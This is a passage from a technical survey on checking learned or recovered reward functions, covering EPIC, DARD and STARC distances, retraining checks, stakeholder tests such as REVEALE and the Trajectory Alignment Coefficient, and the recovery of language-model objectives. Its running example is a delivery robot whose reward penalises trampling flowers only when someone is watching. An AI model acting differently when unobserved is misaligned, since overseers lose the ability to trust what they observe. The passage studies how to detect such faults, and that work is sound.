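Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps, and they built a reward function called "Mirage" to show what happens without it. Their agent moves through a maze to a goal behind a wall. Mirage matches the true reward except near a spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. They compared Mirage with rewards learned from numerical labels, from preferences and by adversarial IRL, sampling steps either from random movement or from a mixture of random and expert movement.

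| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, mixed steps | True return of a new policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

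Random movement rarely reaches the mirage, so Mirage appears to be the best of the imperfect rewards when judged on those steps. The mixture gets around the wall and then strays from the goal often enough to reach the mirage. An investigator who doesn't know where a fault lies can't be sure any mixture will reach it, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that every black-box test has this limit.

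### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret. If $\pi_A$ is a best policy for the reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ is a best policy for $R_B$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A)-G_A(\pi_B)\le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here $G_A$ is the return under $R_A$, $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of its rewards, and $K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the steps that the two policies take. If the distribution omits such a step, no finite $K$ works and the bound does not apply, so a distance of 0 on path-only runs does not contradict the theorem.

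The bound is very loose at ordinary distances. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=1$, its smallest possible value, the bound allows a regret of about 1,200 points for the delivery robot, whose actual regret is 2 points. The bound guarantees that regret disappears as the distance approaches 0, but it does not show that a distance of 0.12 is small enough.

The advantage of EPIC distance is that it also covers environments nobody has tested. Gleave and colleagues compare two gridworld rewards that lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of the rewards favours a longer route away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, whereas training an agent in the grid without slipping would suggest that they were equivalent.

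A large EPIC distance doesn't imply high regret. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance between reward functions could imply high regret in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, all policies have the same return, so regret is zero.

### DARD and impossible steps

EPIC's averages in step 2 pair every state with every other, so they include steps that can't happen, such as a robot teleporting across the yard. A formula like $10d-4fw-1$ gives a sensible value for such a step, but a neural network may return almost anything. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from a model of the environment so that the averages cover steps that are possible or nearly so.

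In a simulated robot arm task, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It placed a network trained on preferences closer to the reference reward than one trained on numerical labels, with distances of 0.165 and 0.182, although policies trained on these networks scored 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. DARD ranked the networks correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, but a difference of 0.014 gives little indication that one policy scored less than half as much as the other.

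DARD depends on the model of the environment and assumes the dynamics will stay roughly the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unsuitable when all the steps available from a state earn almost the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. They did not prove a bound on regret.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, STARC, that also ignores S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes. One way to do this is to fix any policy $\pi$, calculate its state values $V^\pi$ under each reward, and use

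$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

This measures how much better or worse the action is than following $\pi$ from the same state. The method then divides each transformed reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

The delivery robot shows what this changes. Suppose that it can only take the steps of the two routes, and that $\pi$ picks a route at random. Under the residents' reward, the path scores 1 above average and the shortcut 1 below, in both kinds of yard. Under the robot's reward, these values switch in an empty yard. Hand-overs score 0, because they are the only option once the robot reaches the door. The rewards therefore agree in one yard and disagree equally in the other, so their correlation is 0. On EPIC's scale, the distances over the 12 steps of both routes in both yards are:

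| Method | Distance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.10 | Hand-overs dominate |
| DARD | 0.38 | Hand-overs drop out, but the averages miss the time that the shortcut saves |
| STARC | 0.71 | Later rewards count in the value of each route |

In a real yard, the robot could also walk away from the door. Both rewards make this a bad choice, so including such steps would lower the STARC and DARD distances.

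For any STARC distance $d$, Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

$J_1$ is the expected return under $R_1$, and $U$ is a constant for the environment. A lower bound of the same form also holds with a smaller constant, so some pair of policies always produces at least that much regret. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

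This bound compares the loss with the difference between the best and worst possible returns, while EPIC's compares it with the size of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues argue that the range of returns is what matters in practice. For example, if the robot can only choose between the two routes, raising the value of a delivery to 100 makes the rewards much larger, but the range of returns is still 2 points and the robot still loses all 2 points in an empty yard.

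| Distance | Low distance guarantees low regret | High distance implies high worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Yes, relative to the size of the rewards and with adequate coverage | No |
| DARD | Not proved | No |
| STARC | Yes, relative to the range of returns in the given environment | Yes |

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above, or 0.873 with a different measure of size. Estimates were much rougher in a continuous robot-arm task. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates still put the five rewards in the expected order, so such estimates can rank candidates but don't show how close any of them is to the reference.

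Skalse and colleagues say that STARC distances take little computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating state values can take about as much work as the policy training these distances are meant to avoid. They propose a distance for cases where the investigator has rewards for only a few steps. In a ten-by-ten grid, for example, there are at least 10,000 conceivable pairings of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different steps. EPIC and DARD both become unreliable when most of the rewards in their averages are missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to compensate, and report better results in seven domains, including the game StarCraft II.

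### Training a new agent on the recovered reward

The older check is to freeze the recovered reward, train a new agent on it from scratch and score that agent on the reference. This measures the consequence people care about, but other things affect the score too:

- Training may fail even if the reward is right. Investigators can look for this by also training agents on the reference reward, as Gleave and colleagues did in their maze.
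- The test environment may not expose the fault. A robot retrained on $10d-4fw-1$ earns a perfect 6 if somebody is always in the test yard, and an average of 5 if the yard is empty half the time.
- The investigator may score the wrong agent. Preference learning and adversarial IRL both train a policy alongside the reward, and that policy can do well on a reward that would not teach a new one. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards scored about −27 and −31.

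McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this last problem for rewards learned from preferences. They generated the preferences from a known reward, so they could score every agent exactly. In the half-cheetah running task, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. When the original agent trained longer, it did better, but new agents trained on the finished reward did worse.

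One explanation, from McKinney and colleagues, is that an agent produces mostly good runs when it trains for longer, so the comparisons contain little about the transition from bad behaviour to good. A new agent starts out behaving badly, so the learned reward would give it poor guidance. If this is right, the learned reward could rank good runs correctly and still fail the check.

McKinney and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their other main experiment by calculating a near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly instead of training one. The agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms joined by a doorway. The original agents seldom went into the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and single networks sometimes assigned that room spuriously high rewards. Some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many earned close to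 nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. They caution that these tasks are simple and that averaging may not work as well at a larger scale.

### Low error with high regret

A reward model can also have a tiny average error on test data and still produce high regret. Suppose a model of the residents' reward is wrong only for the flower bed in an empty yard, where it is off by 4 points, and that this case makes up one test step in 10,000. The model's average error is 0.0004, but an agent that maximises the modelled reward takes the shortcut in every empty yard.

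Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given data distribution that covers every possible step, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret. In the example, an average error below 0.0002 would be too small to change the route, but if the critical step were ten times rarer, that threshold would be ten times lower. Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when training penalises the agent for moving away from a starting policy, as is common with language models.

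The largest error on any step gives a guarantee that holds for any data distribution. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that the best achievable returns under an estimated reward and its target differ by at most this error divided by $1-\gamma$. But for a neural network, it is usually impossible to check every step to find the largest error.

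### Recent results

Recent evidence casts doubt on a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a general sign of a better reward model, although the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods that revise a reward function over several rounds. Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the reference, and the rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of simulated robot tasks and +0.08 on another. Both correlations would be clearly negative if closeness predicted success.

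The sampling may be part of the reason. The comparison used 1,024 steps from policies that were already competent, and Gleave and colleagues warn against such narrow coverage. Many different rewards may also lead to success on these tasks, in which case distance from one reference matters little.

A large distance can reflect something about the agent that the reference leaves out. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns separate rewards for different ways of doing the same task. In a reaching task, the reference reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to the target, while each learned reward also penalises arm positions absent from the demonstrations it was learned from. The individual rewards were therefore far from the reference, but taking the highest of them at each step reduced the distance. An investigator should check which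 steps cause a large distance before calling the recovered reward wrong.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories. This avoids both step-by-step correlation and retraining, which according to the paper takes too much computation for its long tasks. For the delivery robot, ranking the two routes in each yard is enough to expose the fault, because the rewards agree when somebody is present and disagree when nobody is. But if most of the trajectories are failed deliveries, both rewards will rank those last, and the overall agreement will look high again. People can also provide the rankings, so this approach is useful when nobody can write the reference down as a formula.

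Another option in that situation, suggested by Gleave and colleagues, is to recover the reward by several methods, group the results by EPIC distance and put more trust in the larger groups. This helps if the methods make different mistakes. If they all learned from recordings made in occupied yards, they could agree on the residents' reward rather than the robot's.

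## Asking stakeholders whether the reward is what they intended

The distances in the previous section all need a reference reward, and usually nobody can write one down. The residents want quick deliveries and undamaged flowers, but few of them could say whether the flower penalty should be 4 or 3. They can, however, judge an explanation, answer a question about a particular situation or rank recorded runs. Researchers have built a checking method on each of these abilities.

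All of these methods depend on which situations people are asked to judge. For the delivery robot, a good question is "Nobody is in the yard. Should the robot take the path, or go through the flower bed and arrive two steps sooner?" The residents' own reward favours the path by 6 to 4, while the robot's favours the shortcut by 8 to 6, so the residents' answer will conflict with the robot's choice. The same question about an occupied yard is useless because both rewards then favour the path by 6 to 4, and an investigator who considered them equally likely before asking will still do so afterwards. But residents would think of the occupied yard first, because they have only seen the robot while they were in the yard.

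### Correcting an explanation

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), present a procedure called REVEALE for rewards that an agent has inferred from ranked trajectories. In their running example, a car has to learn when to stop. Every dog in the recordings has a person with it, so the data fit "stop for people with dogs" just as well as "stop for people or dogs". A car that learned the first rule might not stop for a stray dog. REVEALE tries to catch such errors before anyone uses the reward:

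1. Compute a probability for each candidate reward function from the ranked trajectories, and pick the most probable candidate.
2. Choose some states from the recordings. For each one, show a human tester the reward and its attribution to the features.
3. If the tester rejects an explanation, ask for the correct attribution. A tester who cannot supply one can compare the rejected explanation with another candidate's and pick the better of the two.
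4. Update the probabilities and repeat until the tester approves every explanation.

The update adds a term to Bayesian IRL:

$$P(R\mid D,C)\propto P(C\mid R)\,P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

Here $D$ is the set of ranked trajectories and $C$ is the tester's feedback. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $P(C\mid R)$ is zero if $R$ conflicts with any of the feedback, and the same positive constant otherwise. Suppose the tester prefers the explanation from candidate $R_1$ to the one from $R_2$ at state $s$. A reward function $R$ agrees with this choice if its own attribution $X_R(s)$ is closer to the preferred one:

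$$\text{dist}\big(X_{R_1}(s),X_R(s)\big)<\text{dist}\big(X_{R_2}(s),X_R(s)\big)$$

For the delivery robot, a useful state to explain is the flower bed with somebody in the yard. Both rewards give −5 there, but only the robot's has a nonzero gradient for $w$. If the explanation leads a resident to ask why her presence should matter, she has found the fault without having to imagine an empty yard. Explaining an ordinary step on the path would not have helped her find it, because both rewards have the same gradients there when somebody is present.

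Because of the zero in $P(C\mid R)$, one careless answer can permanently rule out the correct reward. When the reward is a neural network, Mahmud and colleagues instead add a term to the training loss that penalizes disagreement with the tester, so a mistake does less damage. Their earlier workshop paper, *REVEALE*, also lets the tester decline to answer.

For a weighted sum of features, they prove that one correct gradient determines the whole reward. But that gradient is the list of weights, so a tester who could supply it could have written the reward in the first place. Comparisons are more realistic. If the explanations were random vectors, each comparison would halve the remaining candidates on average, so seven would rule out more than 99% of them. Real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 comparisons for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. At one a minute,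 256 comparisons would take a resident over four hours.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated tasks, each with a misleading pattern in the recordings. In LavaLand, for instance, the recordings contain no lava. The table shows the average return of policies trained on each learned reward, with feedback given as comparisons.

| Task | No feedback | Gradients | LIME | Saliency maps | True reward |
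|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Road navigation | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients nearly matched the true reward in four of the five tasks. More trajectories would not have achieved this, because the accuracy of ordinary IRL stopped improving at 128 trajectories when the reward was a weighted sum and at 1,024 when it was a neural network.

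In DogWalk, the saliency maps showed the size of each feature's influence but not its direction. The tester could therefore confirm that dogs mattered to the reward but couldn't tell whether the car would gain or lose by stopping for them. The resulting policy did far worse than one trained without any feedback, even though the tester's answers were correct. Mahmud and colleagues report no trial with human testers, so the table only shows results for a tester who makes no mistakes.

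### A short test for any agent

REVEALE repairs a reward as it goes, while *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) only tests whether an agent's values are aligned. The paper describes its goal as a kind of "driver's test", a small set of questions that the tester prepares once and can then put to any agent.

Here, an agent is aligned if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under the human's. Sharing one best policy is not enough. If a robot's reward is 0 everywhere, taking the path is a best policy, but so is trampling the flowers.

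If both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, the test reduces to a list of inequalities. For each state, the tester takes a best action and a worse one, and calculates how the expected feature counts differ between them. The agent's weights must give this difference a positive value. Many of the inequalities follow from others, and linear programming removes the redundant ones. Suppose the delivery robot can only take the path, take the shortcut or end the episode at the charging dock, one step from the start. Three questions then cover everything:

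| Question | Path's lead under the residents' reward | Path's lead under the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Path or shortcut, somebody in the yard | 2 | 2 |
| Path or shortcut, empty yard | 2 | −2 |
| Path or dock | 7 | 7 |

The robot fails on the second question, so it is not aligned.

The assumption about shared features is fragile. This table requires the list of features to include "in the flower bed while somebody is there". If the tester lists only deliveries, flowers and steps, the first two questions produce the same inequality, and the software deletes one of them as redundant. If it deletes the question about the empty yard, the robot passes. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They point out that a neural network can supply complex features and that some robots can detect when they need a new one, but neither helps if nobody has thought about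 whether somebody is watching.

The guarantee also requires an agent that always chooses optimally under its own reward. The tester must be able to query the agent's reward weights, its rewards for particular states, its values or its preferences between trajectories. If the policy is a black box, the tester can only ask what the agent would do in a given state. No such test can prove alignment, because an agent that acts correctly once may act differently the next time.

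Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing states for these weaker tests. The first picks the states where a wrong action loses the most reward, but it produced many redundant questions. The second adapts an algorithm for teaching a reward through examples and was the most accurate of the three in random grids. The third uses the states that give rise to the inequalities. It needed fewer questions than the second but let more misaligned agents pass.

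None of this helps residents who cannot write down their reward, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's preferences. They collect comparisons between trajectories and keep only the informative ones as test questions. In a driving simulator with artificial preferences, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only six of its original 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%, which is high enough to help find suspicious agents but too low to certify an agent.

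A tester who can construct any environment and see the agent's complete policy in it provably needs only two environments to check alignment in all others with the same states. Recovering the agent's reward takes more environments as the number of states grows, so checking a reward is easier than recovering it, at least for a tester with these abilities and an explicit reward to check against.

### Comparing rankings

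A pass or a fail does not show whether a revised reward is better than the last one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks them by return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

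$P$ is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the paper's example, a car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. Most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking of the four options agrees with the ranking by expected return on five of the six pairs and disagrees on one, which gives $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

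Failed deliveries can hide the robot's fault here too, by raising the coefficient. If the residents rank only the path and the shortcut in each kind of yard, the coefficient is 0, which is a clear warning. If they also rank a run that ends at the dock and one where the robot wanders for ten steps, the two rankings disagree on only one pair in twelve, and the coefficient rises to 0.83. It counts every pair equally, so an investigator should also look at which pairs the rankings disagree on.

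The two trajectories in a pair should have the same starting conditions, because potential shaping adds an amount that depends on the start. It could therefore change how a run in an empty yard compares with one in an occupied yard. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged exactly when this rule holds. The coefficient can also compare two reward functions, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to score learned rewards against known ones. The scores for five learning methods on three simulated robot tasks range from −0.01 to 0.88, but they cover only trajectories that the agents encountered in training.

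A study in the 2025 paper tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a better reward. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners were asked to pick the better of two reward functions for a small grid world where an agent must eat and drink. They all saw a ranking of 12 trajectories. Without the coefficient, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. With it, they did so 93% of the time and reported less mental effort. Adding a plot of the two rankings raised the figure to 95%. Several participants liked the plot because it showed which trajectories the reward had misplaced.

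In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, six of them with the coefficient and five without. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the target in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points, which is only possible if one person's agents succeeded almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

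In both studies, the participants were specialists trying to satisfy someone else. The "expert" ranking in the first study came from the task's scoring rule, and the expert in the second was one of the researchers. Neither research team asked the people affected by an agent whether its reward was right.

### Whether people understand reward explanations

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, list six ways to explain a reward function. This is how they might look for the delivery robot:

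| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The whole function | $10d-4fw-1$ |
| The most important features | Deliveries earn 10, and each step costs 1 |
| An abstraction | The robot values speed and avoids visible damage |
| Best and worst trajectories | A film of each route |
| A summary of the policy | What the robot does at the fork in the yard |
| Reward decomposition | Shortcut in an empty yard: delivery 10, flowers 0, time −2 |

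They also propose four ways to test what people have understood. Participants describe the agent's reasoning in their own words, select and weight the features they think it uses, choose between trajectories as they think the agent would, and demonstrate what they think is its best trajectory. The demonstration's score is its return as a share of the best possible return. A resident who thinks the robot takes the path in an empty yard would score 75% (6 out of 8) despite being wrong about the one thing she needed to know.

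In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah found that showing people the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity, although complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions were the next best, and in complex settings they also reduced the workload. As the number of features grew, people understood less and found the task more demanding. Sanneman and Shah had predicted that descriptions of features would work better for simple rewards and examples of behaviour for complex ones, but their experiments did not support the second prediction. Sanneman and Tucker (2024) have since used information theory to generate abstractions automatically, and studied how people's workload and understanding vary with the amount of detail.

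Summarizing the reward in abstract terms for a resident is attractive but risky. "Avoids visible damage" is accurate, but the software could just as easily have merged $f$ and $w$ into "avoids damage", which is shorter and hides the fault by dropping the word "visible".

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-documented experiment with non-specialists. The researchers showed 124 people an agent playing a simple war game in which it chose which of four targets to attack. Participants predicted each of its 14 choices before seeing what it did. One group received no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the future reward the agent expected, divided by type, and one saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

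Only the group with both explanations scored significantly better than the group with none ($p=0.005$). With the groups pooled, participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, did better than those who did not ($p=0.012$). The corresponding effect of the maps was weaker ($p=0.086$).

The predictions, however, did not get more accurate over the session, and at three of the 14 decisions the group with both explanations did worst. Some of its members tried to take everything into account and abandoned a simple, correct answer. This group also accounted for 63% of the cases where somebody ran out of time. In the journal version, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues call the combined explanation "far from a panacea".

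The agent had a fault that the researchers had not planned. It predicted large penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants mentioned this, all of whom had seen the reward bars. The fault arose because the agent had sometimes hit friendly units while exploring at random during training, and its value estimates still reflected those penalties. Someone who saw the bars and asked the designers to lower the penalty would have been asking them to change a reward function that had not caused the fault.

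Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents with different priorities in a driving simulator and the game Pacman, then asked people to work out what each agent cared about. Reward bars helped in both environments. Summaries of important moments helped in Pacman, and combining the two was useful when the agent's priorities were nearly equal. Reading the weights can mislead. In Pacman, an ordinary pill earned 1 point and a ghost at least 20 before any reweighting, but the agent concentrated on pills because the maze contains so many of them.

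*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* comes closest to the residents' problem. Its robot must balance travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas as it crosses a building. For each plan, the explanation describes an alternative, what it would improve, what it would worsen and why the robot rejected it. Participants judged whether the plan was the best one for a preference the researchers had given them, and the explanations significantly improved their accuracy and confidence. Most residents would immediately know whether they agreed with a similar explanation from the delivery robot, such as "Another path would avoid the flower bed but take two more steps. Avoiding the flower bed is not worth two steps."

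### What an approval is worth

An approval is weaker evidence the more often people would also approve a wrong reward. Suppose stakeholders accept an explanation of the right reward 90% of the time and an explanation of a faulty one 60% of the time. If the two are equally likely beforehand, an approval raises the probability that the reward is right from 50% to only 60%, while a rejection lowers it to 20%. An investigator can estimate how often stakeholders approve faulty rewards by deliberately including a few in the session and counting the approvals.

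Stakeholders may approve a faulty reward because a true explanation can still reassure them for the wrong reason. If the explanation for an occupied yard is "the robot avoids the flower bed because it would lose 4 points", it is correct and will please every resident. The saliency maps in DogWalk were also accurate, and they still led to bad driving. When testers compare two explanations, choosing the better one does not mean that either is acceptable, so they need a way to answer "neither".

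People also judge only the situations they are shown. Ten approvals of the robot's behavior in an occupied yard are worth little more than one, because they all leave out the same situations. Questions for residents, like tests of the robot, should target situations where the remaining candidate reward functions disagree. If the investigator can't find any, asking about randomly chosen hours of the day would at least cover some when nobody is home.

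An approval can also go out of date. Residents who don't mind the shortcut in January, when nothing is growing, may object to it in June. The reward may need a new feature, such as the season, or the residents may have changed their minds. Either way, asking them to rank the same dozen runs again takes little time and doesn't require running the robot. The coefficient between the old and new rankings shows how far their preferences have moved.

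Finally, people do not always report what they think. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their metric could mislead designers if a person's ranking does not reflect their real beliefs. For example, a resident who suspects her neighbours will complain about slow deliveries may overstate how much she cares about flowers.

### When stakeholders disagree

So far the residents have had one reward between them. Suppose instead that six are in a hurry and would set the flower penalty at 1, while four are gardeners and would set it at 10. These are the returns, whether or not anybody is in the yard:

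| | Path | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Six residents in a hurry | 6 | 7 |
| Four gardeners | 6 | −2 |
| Average | 6 | 3.4 |

Muslimani and colleagues leave working with several experts to future work, and the other methods also assume a single reward to check against. With several groups of stakeholders, an investigator can consider each group's answers separately, combine them, or give some groups a veto.

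A natural way to start is to check the reward against each group separately. For a reward that favours the shortcut, the coefficient on this question is 1 for the hurried residents and −1 for the gardeners. If the investigator pools all ten answers, the score is 0.2, and no other reward can do better. A low pooled score may therefore mean that the reward is faulty or that the residents disagree, and the investigator can only tell which from the separate scores. Separate scoring takes more questions, though, and somebody has to decide who belongs to which group. A gardener who is waiting for medicine belongs to both. The robot also still has to take one route, and the separate scores don't determine which.

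The decision depends on how the investigator combines the answers. A majority vote sends the robot through the flowers, while averaging the rewards sends it along the path. The average takes account of how strongly people feel, which seems fair to the gardeners, who have far more to lose. But it requires everybody's rewards to be in the same units, and neither choices nor rankings reveal the units. Multiplying the hurried residents' rewards by 6 would not change any of their choices, but the average would then favour the shortcut. The investigator could scale each person's rewards so that the two routes are 1 point apart, but with only two options, averaging would then give the same result as a majority vote.

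Voting treats everyone equally and needs no common unit. It ignores the strength of people's preferences, and with three or more options it may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose the robot can also leave parcels at the gate, and three residents have these preferences:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Path | Shortcut | Gate |
| B | Shortcut | Gate | Path |
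| C | Gate | Path | Shortcut |

Two of the three stakeholders prefer the path over the shortcut, two prefer the shortcut over the gate, and two prefer the gate over the path. No reward function can match all three majorities, because the first two require the path to have a higher return than the gate, and the third requires it to have a lower one.

The training method can also settle a disagreement without anyone noticing. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) turn the coefficient into Soft-TAC, a training objective for reward models. They prove that, in the limit where only the order of the returns matters, wrong labels do not change the best reward as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. This helps if the wrong labels are slips. But if 40% of the residents prefer the path and the designers pool everybody's answers, the objective treats those 40% as noise, and the reward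 model learns the same reward as if everybody had chosen the shortcut. The more common cross-entropy objective would give the shortcut a lead of $\ln(60/40)\approx0.4$ points, which records the split but looks like a mild preference that everybody shares.

A veto protects people whom the others would outvote. It suits harms that no number of quick deliveries should outweigh, such as driving through a sandpit while children are playing in it. In Brown and colleagues' test, each person with a veto would add inequalities that the reward must satisfy. With a step cost of 1, the gardeners need a flower penalty above 2 and the hurried residents need one below 2. If both groups have a veto, no reward passes and the robot stays in its shed, which favours people who don't need parcels. Vetoes therefore work best for a short list of specific outcomes, agreed before anyone knows which reward they will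 block. Even then, people have a reason to present ordinary preferences as serious harms.

Sometimes the disagreement shows that the reward lacks a feature. The hurried residents may want the shortcut only for urgent parcels, and the gardeners may not mind it for those. Adding "urgent" to the features would let one reward satisfy both groups. Another option may be to change the yard. If a new gate cut the path to one ordinary step before the hand-over, the path's return would rise to 8, and all ten residents would prefer it to the shortcut.

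## Recovering the objectives of language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They usually then train it further with reinforcement learning. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

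### Answers as actions

One way to apply the earlier definitions is to treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The investigator then knows the dynamics exactly, because choosing a token adds it to the end of the text. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token answers, so any set of recordings covers almost none of them.

A language model usually receives one reward, for the finished answer. Dividing it among the tokens is arbitrary, because potential shaping can move reward from one token to another without changing which answers are best. It is often simpler to treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action.

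RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, write the quantity to maximise for a prompt $p$ and an answer $o$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid p)}[R(o)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid p)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid p)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving them. The policy that maximises this expression is

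$$\pi(o\mid p)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid p)\,e^{R(o)/\beta}}{Z(p)}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula again, except that it starts from the reference model's habits instead of treating all answers alike. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes $Z$:

$$R(o_1)-R(o_2)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(o_1\mid p)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_1\mid p)}{\pi(o_2\mid p)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_2\mid p)}$$

Suppose a trained model gives a certain polite answer 40% of the time and a certain curt one 5% of the time. If the reference model gave each 20% of the time, training made the polite answer eight times as likely relative to the curt one. With $\beta=0.1$, the polite answer's reward was therefore about 0.2 higher. If the reference model already gave them 40% and 5% of the time, the two answers had the same reward.

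An investigator who can query only the finished model cannot tell these cases apart. Having the reference model helps recover the objective of the last stage of training, but earlier stages had their own objectives, whose effects can remain. For example, the maze agents that Brown and Young trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage. The formula also assumes that training found the best policy, which may not be true.

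Outsiders can seldom avoid these difficulties by examining the reward model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that no major lab had openly released one. Some developers have no reward model to release, because methods such as direct preference optimisation train the language model directly on people's comparisons of responses.

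### Recovering a toxicity reward

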